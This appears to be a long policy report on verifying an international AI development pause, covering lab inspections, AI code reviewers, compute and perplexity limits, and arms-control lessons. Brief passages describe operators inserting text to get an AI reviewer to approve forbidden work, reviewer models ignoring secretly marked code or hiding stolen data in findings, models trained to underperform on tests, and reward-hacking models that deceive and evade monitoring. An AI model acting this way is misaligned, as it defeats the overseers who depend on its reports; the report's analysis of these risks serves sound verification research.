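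American companies are moving toward a domestic version of inspection. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The audits could give the companies practice at opening their records to outsiders, but the auditors would not be accountable to China.

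*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now and lists the labor it takes as its main weakness. The most demanding audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined these audits considered them "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

### Whole-Lab Inspection

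Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments need not wait for better tools. Under their proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier AI companies. They could walk through offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security but could not change anything.

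Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log the jobs that run on their chips, so a company could give inspectors what they need by granting read-only access to those systems. Inspectors could then find the jobs that use the most compute and ask what they are for. They could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, or measure how much a model improves after pretraining. AI agents belonging to the company or a trusted outsider would search the records and pass possible violations to the inspectors.

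This would be largely effective at a company whose managers meant to comply. An unauthorized project by a few employees would show up in messages, code and chip records, which they could not easily falsify consistently. A company cheating under orders from its government could hide much more, because the logs come from its own computers and it could leave out a whole cluster. Network taps and reruns are meant to show that the records account for all the work, but engineers have not finished developing these tools. Without them, inspectors would have to rely on visits, cameras and inconsistencies in the records.

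Choussat and Khoja would look for hidden sites by auditing chipmakers. Inspectors would compare production and sales records with the chips that companies had declared, then use satellite pictures and electricity data as an extra precaution. This is a reasonable way to look for a large hidden project, but it does little to find a cluster of eight chips. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and expects it to get worse as AI systems learn to do research, because a covert project that now needs both experts and chips might later need only chips.

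A commenter on the forum version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that national security agencies would keep classified sites closed. The reply was that the chip accounts would still show that a site had chips, and that refusing to admit inspectors would be reason enough to act against it. This plan responds to secrecy but would not verify what the chips were doing.

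The claim that a slowdown needs no new technology is therefore only partly right. Governments could send inspectors into known companies now and would learn a great deal. But the proposal depends on chip accounts, which do not yet exist, to find hidden research, and on AI agents to review the mass of records inside a large company.

### What AI reviewers add

Suppose a company's employees and AI agents produce 100,000 code changes and experiment records a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 2,000 inspectors. By comparison, the UN had 111 inspectors in all of Iraq in January 2003. If an AI reviewer read everything and wrongly flagged one in 200 permitted items, the inspectors would have about 500 false flags a day to check. At half an hour each, this would take about 31 people.

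AI reviewers could also work fast enough to prevent a violation, by examining the code for each job before it starts. A large declared data center could reach the Scher treaty's ceiling in hours, so an inspector who read last month's logs would find the violation too late to stop it.

A research project produces many records, so a reviewer can detect forbidden work without catching every forbidden change. A reviewer that caught only 10 percent of these changes would have a 99.5 percent chance of catching at least one of 50, if its mistakes were independent. In practice they would not be independent, because a disguise that hides one change will probably hide the next.

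AI reviewers could also help protect a company's secrets. Scher describes reviewers that read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what bears on compliance. For example, a reviewer could report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing inspectors the algorithm. An operator could erase an AI reviewer's memory after each job, which is not possible with a human auditor.

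This protection weakens when a flag is hard to judge, because someone has to decide whether the algorithm is both new and forbidden, which is difficult without looking at it. With 500 false flags a day, human inspectors would soon see much of the company's work, so a low false-alarm rate would protect secrets as well as save labor. The company could be allowed to explain a flag first, so that only disputed cases go to a person.

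### Reading Huawei's code

Britain has tried code review on a supplier it did not trust. Since 2010, a center in Oxfordshire has examined the software and equipment that the Chinese company Huawei supplies to British telephone networks. Huawei owns the center, but the British government vets the staff to the standard it uses for its intelligence services. In 2020 the 39 staff produced 30 reports, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Each report therefore took more than one person-year, though the pandemic often kept staff out of the building that year.

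The reviewers found serious flaws, and Huawei fixed them. But reviewers can learn about a product from source code, the version that programmers write, only if the product contains the same code. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that the British authorities wanted the center to be able to build the program from the source code and show that the result matches the software in the network. In 2020, ten years after the center opened, Huawei met this standard for eight versions of its products and promised to extend it to the rest.

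The HCSEC Oversight Board, which supervised the center, had already warned in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018) that it could provide only "limited assurance" about the long-term risks. In its later report, the board also insisted that Britain must be free to choose which products the center examined, because a contractual matter had restricted that choice in 2020.

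Inspectors of AI research would have to choose for themselves what to review, and they would need proof that the code they reviewed was the code that ran. Rerunning the code on trusted chips could provide that proof. Reviewing the code would help show whether the rules allowed the program, which a rerun cannot do.

Huawei had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. The center looked for security flaws, which engineers know how to recognize, whereas reviewers of AI research would look for forbidden ideas, which no treaty has yet defined.

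### Measured error rates

Scher names commercial tools, such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot, that inspectors might adapt to look for violations, but he gives no figure for how many violations they would miss. Nobody could measure that properly until the parties had agreed on what counts as a violation. Better figures exist for automated work that is similar in some respects to looking for violations.

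For decades, the test-ban network has used software to group station signals that seem to come from the same event, and human analysts then check the resulting list of events. Ali and Alamneh report that the software still combines unrelated signals and misses real events. Analysts have had to add about 20 percent of the events in their reviewed list by hand. From January 2018 to April 2021, the automatic list contained 195,941 events and the reviewed list 160,470. If a fifth of the reviewed events were additions, the analysts rejected about a third of the events on the automatic list.

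In January 2018, the network added a second program that used a different statistical method to suggest events the first had missed. The reviewed list grew by 4.6 percent. Two AI reviewers that work differently might likewise catch more than either would alone.

Another automatic step then removes events that look natural. In *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect 65 to 70 percent of the reviewed events to remain. Governments have to judge those. The whole process deals with earthquakes and mining blasts, which nobody has designed to fool the software.

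Satellite analysis is less well tested, and the evidence for its use on data centers comes from the small classifier test described earlier. Opponents can also attack such systems directly. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) draws on research into camouflage patterns that mislead aerial detectors and into hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a detector's training data. A state that knew which software was being used to search for its data centers could test its camouflage against that software before building.

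Some agencies use AI mainly to decide where people should inspect. The US Food and Drug Administration has been piloting one-day inspections at sites that its AI helps identify as low-risk, according to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*. These visits supplement ordinary inspections. Inspectors enforcing an AI pause would also need to avoid relying only on the software's rankings, because violators would try to look low-risk and only random visits could reveal whether the rankings were correct.

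### Whose reviewer, and who decides

An operator could disguise forbidden research in ordinary-looking code, or insert text that gets a language model to approve it. Scher compares this to the tricks people already use to get past chatbots' safety filters. Inspectors could measure the risk by planting known violations among a company's real records and counting how many the AI reviewer caught. They would need to invent new disguises regularly, as the researchers who tested power monitoring did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the value of all such methods depends on whether the AI systems prove competent, trustworthy and hard to manipulate.

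Rivals would also disagree about whose model to use. China would suspect an American model of flagging harmless Chinese work or leaking what it read, and the United States would suspect a Chinese model of ignoring code that carried a secret mark. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents. This is the cheapest option, but the company under inspection would supply the AI that reviews its work.

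Each side could instead run its own reviewer on the same files, inside a sealed room like the one proposed for reruns. A violation would then go undetected only if both models missed it, and a false accusation by one would show up as a disagreement. The room would still have to stop either model from hiding stolen information in its findings. This is easier if a finding can only be "pass" or "flag", but without a written explanation, the people settling a disagreement would have very little information to use.

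A panel with members from both sides would probably make the judgment, and its members would need to understand AI research well enough to tell a new method from a routine adjustment. They might also excuse companies from their own country, or get used to dismissing flags after months of false alarms.

Researchers from China and the West have begun to discuss how to develop tools that both sides would accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider mutually trusted research on verification and say that practical arrangements will need more testing and must involve public authorities and industry. A joint test of AI reviewers could start with published code, which would let both countries compare their models' errors without exposing any company's secrets.

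## How falling compute needs weaken a compute limit

A ban on training runs above a fixed number of operations gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. They redesign the model, choose better data or change the training procedure. Researchers measure these gains in algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

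### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

The central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold a year. To get it, they first needed one scale of capability that covered both old and new models, since any single benchmark soon becomes too easy. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted them to the formula

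score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On this scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's gain in b through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

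The result depends heavily on k. The first Llama generation implies a fivefold fall in compute needs each year, the second fourfold and the third twentyfold. The full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

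In the same data, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have happened with training compute held constant. A treaty that froze the size of training runs but did not restrict research might therefore stop a little less than half of the progress.

### A capability that costs 10^25 FLOP today

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25 / 6^t after t years. The table shows how long three groups of chips would need to do that much computation, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100-equivalent. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably recognize, and the Scher treaty lets an owner keep up to 16 outside monitored sites.

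| Years from now | FLOP needed | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 29 days | 10 months | 50 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5 days | 7 weeks | 8 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 19 hours | 8 days | 17 months |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 3 hours | 32 hours | 12 weeks |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would fall below the Scher treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months. To keep restricting it, the parties would have to lower the ceiling tenfold every 15 months. If the requirement instead fell fourfold a year, it would be about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If it fell twentyfold a year, it would be about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, which the treaty would not restrict at all.

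The later rows are the least reliable. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, but they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little, or even hurt, in small runs. A group with a few hidden chips would then gain less each year than a company with a large data center.

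Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold below which a given measure stops working. As AI development needs less compute, a treaty moves closer to that point even if nobody cheats.

### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), cofounder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute, and he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

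Anthropic earlier supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress.

The disclosure also matters for judging a rival's progress from its chips. If outsiders overestimated the compute used for well-known commercial models, they could also overestimate what a secret project needs and dismiss a site as too small to matter.

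Plan A is particularly vulnerable to falling compute needs because it makes all AI research public, assuming that monitors will be watching every cluster large enough to use it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) asked whether unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A had modeled, and that the pause therefore could not last as long.

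Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that better methods would since have cut the compute needed for an equally capable model to about 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would still need ten months to train a model that matches Fable 5.0.

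### How far a research ban could slow the trend

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that gives some idea of what the Scher treaty's restrictions on research could achieve:

rate of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes work by AI systems, and research compute is the compute used to run experiments. If a ban cut both to a tenth of their former levels, progress would also fall to a tenth, and the compute requirement would take ten years to fall sixfold. If it cut only research compute to a tenth, progress would fall to about 35 percent of its former rate, and the requirement would still drop by almost half every year.

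The second case may be closer to what a pause would produce, because existing AI systems would stay in use and many can do research, so labor might not fall much. The exponents come from one model of how AI companies work, and a cut this deep is far outside normal experience.

A ban would work slowly at first, because companies have methods they have not yet used in a large model, and their staff would still know them. People would also develop some new ideas on clusters too small for anyone to find.

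### What a limit on pretraining leaves out

Developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before these later stages, so lower is better. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a post on a Chinese technology blog, reports several OpenAI models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

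| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 was far more capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

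A treaty can count reinforcement learning toward its FLOP limit, and Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes it, but checking the count is harder. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempted answers, which is inference, so an operator could try to pass it off as work for customers.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model a little further on selected examples, can take very little compute. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which 16 H100s could finish in 26 hours. In a technique called distillation, the examples are answers written by a stronger model. The smaller model then benefits from compute that is not counted in its own total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason. The strongest existing models would still answer questions during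 a pause, so people could keep distilling them.

A limit on training also does not cover the computing a model does while it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and they generally do better on hard problems when they can write more of them. For a model with 100 billion weights, writing a million tokens takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. An operator could do this five million times with the computing used by one training run at the Scher treaty's ceiling. As the world's stock of chips grew, operators could run models for longer on each problem without training anything.

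### Training across many sites

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training one model across distant sites with far less communication than usual. Each site trains its own copy for hundreds of steps, and then the sites combine their changes.

The startup Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with chips on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. In 2026, contributors trained Covenant-72B over the internet. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half of the Scher treaty's ceiling and about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, the upper bound that Anthropic gave for most of its models.

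If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it closes a two-hundredfold compute gap in about three years. By about the end of 2029, a group that could only manage a training run the size of Covenant-72B's might therefore match the capability of a 2026 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, if it had the newest methods.

A government could probably train a model across separate sites more efficiently than contributors on ordinary internet connections, because it could link a few secret sites with its own fiber. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, takes 80 seconds to send at 10 gigabits a second. If the sites exchanged updates once an hour, the link would be idle most of the time. Ten sites of 1,000 chips each might then do much of the work of one 10,000-chip site while being harder to recognize from above. The public runs are too small to show how much efficiency would be lost at frontier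 scale.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers measure the model instead of the compute used to train it. A model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

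GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until their ability to monitor AI behavior has reached a concrete milestone.

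OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits on November 30. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over a FLOP limit because better pretraining methods do not weaken it. A limit set at a loss of 0.70 still applies if a developer reaches that loss with a tenth of the compute.

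Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but objects that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic found in experiments in 2025 that models that learn to collect rewards by cheating can go on to deceive people and evade monitoring. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another objection from Anthropic's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

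The companies' scores are not comparable either, because each company tests its models on its own private code. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic also splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Testing every company's models on the same text and measuring loss per character would remove most of this difference. It would not help with reinforcement learning, which would need one of Pachocki's unspecified "other measurements".

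### Which yardsticks an outsider could check

| Yardstick | Does it keep up with better algorithms? | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | No | Chip counts and power data, plus job records or reruns |
| Perplexity | Yes, for pretraining | The model as it was before post-training, and text the developer did not choose |
| Capability tests | Yes | The finished model, and some assurance that it is doing its best |
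| Share of compute spent on research | Only partly | A complete log of the company's computing |
| Share of research done by AI | It can warn of faster progress | Staff, internal records and experiments |

Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but a company near a perplexity limit would want its model to predict the test text badly. It could choose unusually difficult text or hand over an earlier version of the model. Inspectors would have to supply the text themselves, run the test in a sealed room like the one proposed for reruns, and confirm that the company's products came from the model they had tested.

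Outsiders can test the capability of released models without anyone's permission. Ho and colleagues' method could use such tests to give a rough warning that a pause is being violated, because capability should stop rising during a pause. In their simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. It cannot be applied to models that a company keeps to itself. Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and a developer could train one to perform badly on the tests.

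*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable, in one example cutting it from 66 percent to 20 percent. Companies would log the chip-hours, user, model and data for every job. Dean and Larsen say the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, a company with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 6,000 of them, enough for 10^25 FLOP in seven weeks.

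Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who would verify such figures.

The evaluation organization METR had extensive access to Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information could have helped other developers move faster. A Chinese inspector would probably get less access than METR did, and a Chinese government reading the published report would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the removed evidence.

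## Sovereignty, secrets and surveillance

Governments, like Anthropic with METR's report, worry about how others could use what an inspector learns. They usually refuse when a rival asks to inspect their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is that inspectors would learn more than whether the state was complying. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain the refusals, because a state could end its rival's fear by letting inspectors look everywhere.

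### How much inspectors may see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period, an attempt to build a new weapon costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitor notices it with probability τ. Leaving out a discount for delayed payoffs, the state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the largest reward the deal can give the state for complying, and G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if the monitor caught and punished it. The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating, since it loses the reward if the weapon works or if the monitor detects the attempt.

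Suppose k is 1, λ is 10 percent and S is 10. The monitor has to notice at least a third of failed attempts if G is 50, and at least 89 percent if G is 100. The more a weapon would shift the balance of power, the closer the monitoring must be, so a secret training run that might give one country a decisive lead would need very close monitoring.

A state can safely give inspectors only so much access. They may learn so much about its bases, factories and leaders that their own government would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. A state that expects this will refuse that much access, and if adequate detection requires it, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was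 to cheat.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting him. The United States was then helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

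Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard where spies could easily see it. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to military production quickly and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in stock, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

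In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which traveled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of. American officials later realized that they could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. The Americans had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was banned, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

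Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose in all three, but it didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Iraq is also an extreme case, because the government demanding inspections was trying to bring down the one it wanted to inspect.

### Politics as a rival explanation

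Other researchers put more weight on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons.

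They also find that agreements among many countries have weaker verification than those between two equally matched rivals. This finding counts against a pause, which would need strict monitoring in every country with enough chips. However, the scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and the sample contains only agreements that states made, so it cannot show why other negotiations failed.

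Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes so much trouble because the trade-off is usually severe, which leads each side to refuse the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. But Vaynman's 2026 book gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she finds that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

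Soviet leaders accepted inspections under the 1987 missile treaty partly because the narrower inspections put fewer secrets at risk, and partly because they had concluded that their military was using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. A future Chinese or American government might likewise change its mind about how much its secrets matter and accept inspections that its predecessor had refused, without any new technology.

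### Better analysis also means better spying

Using AI to learn more from less access may not ease the trade-off. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) warned that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, and Daley extends the argument to AI. An AI system that can find signs of a forbidden training run in a state's data can also infer other things from the same data. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and, when combined with satellite pictures, hiring records and power use, when its next model is due. The inspecting state could also store the data and analyze them years later with a stronger system, so the inspected state has to worry about inferences that nobody can draw yet.

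Daley works through an agreement in which the United States and China would allow a training run above a set amount of compute only if the state declares it before it starts and accepts monitoring. National laws would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed office would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for inspections when they did not match.

This agreement demands less than a pause, because development continues and each side gets only a warning of what the other is doing. Even so, Daley has to assume that both governments want to avoid surprises, that neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and that the harm of having to catch up in an emergency would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. He does not claim that these conditions hold today, and he acknowledges that a real agreement would need the cooperation of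 other countries with chips.

Under those assumptions, he describes a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts the data it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's hawks use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can speed this up because it makes every piece of data more revealing.

The loop is not inevitable. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access a monitor needs and the access the other side can safely give. A deal becomes harder only if the safe amount falls faster than the needed amount. In the Cold War, better satellites made deals easier, because they made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections. Daley does not measure either effect for AI, so he identifies a danger without showing how large it is.

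Daley proposes that monitoring systems should be "filterable". Engineers would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. The 1987 missile sensor did something similar for one factory. Daley says nobody knows whether this can work for AI against a hostile government.

### What inspectors could learn

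AI data centers often do several kinds of work at once, which makes the separation harder. A monitor looking for forbidden training could come across all of the following.

| Secret | How monitoring could expose it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Computers that rerun declared work have to load them |
| Training methods | Reviewers read code, and job records show what a laboratory is trying |
| Customer data | Network taps copy users' questions, and training data can contain personal details |
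| Military and intelligence work | Chip records, or a refusal to admit inspectors, show which sites do it |
| Capacity to expand | Chip counts, outages and network layouts show how fast a country could scale up and where it would get stuck |

The United Nations brief warns that even basic information, such as a site's location or its computing capacity, could give away other strategic secrets.

Companies, like governments, can block inspections. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips. Inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks, solely to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. The treaty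 proposed by Scher and colleagues would require its agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial secrets. Plan A would avoid much of the trade-secret problem by making AI research public, but this would also give away much of the American lead.

The limited-disclosure tools described earlier could reduce the leak. Lawfare argues that they would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. The United Nations brief, which is more cautious, reports that expert estimates for verification hardware that rivals could use range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility. It also suggests neutral data centers that both sides would jointly build and guard. None of these measures would hide the existence of the inspected sites.

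A government might also decide that inspections would do it little harm because its rival already steals many of its secrets. If the rival has copied a model's weights, letting an inspector see them does no further damage. Spies who can steal weights might also notice a forbidden training run, which would reduce the need for inspections. But theft is usually incomplete, and the victim rarely knows exactly what the thief took. Inspections could confirm which stolen files were genuine and reveal what the rival had missed, including whatever the owner had managed to protect, which is probably what it values most. The argument is therefore stronger for weights that a rival has certainly copied than for secrets in general.

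### What Beijing and Washington have said

China has objected publicly to foreign tracking of chips. On July 31, 2025, its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips, and that American experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (Xinhua, 2025). It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

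In July 2026, China's embassy in Washington criticized plans to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the US defense bill. The embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The US Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16 that requires export licenses for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The department cited a high risk that the chips would end up in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes another aim, to limit Chinese use of such chips over the internet. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning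 the use of American law outside the United States, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Two weeks later Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States must run Fleet Intelligence, its system for checking the identity and location of chips. The system already covered more than 100,000 data center chips, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors to check chips on site.

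In all these cases, the United States or an American company watches chips in other countries. None of the measures would let a foreign inspector into an American data center. The Chinese statements object to this one-sided control but do not say whether China would accept equal monitoring of both countries under a treaty. Equal rules would answer the complaint about American jurisdiction but would not settle the regulator's worry about hidden functions in American chips. The separate monitoring devices described earlier would do more to address that worry.

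### Countries that host other people's data centers

Many countries host large data centers but don't develop leading AI models. A developer could rent chips there to escape monitoring at home, so a pause would have to cover those countries too.

Singapore's first response to the November rule was conciliatory. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws. Minister Josephine Teo said Singapore would seek "trusted access" to AI infrastructure under the restrictions, according to *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (CNA, 2026). The crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

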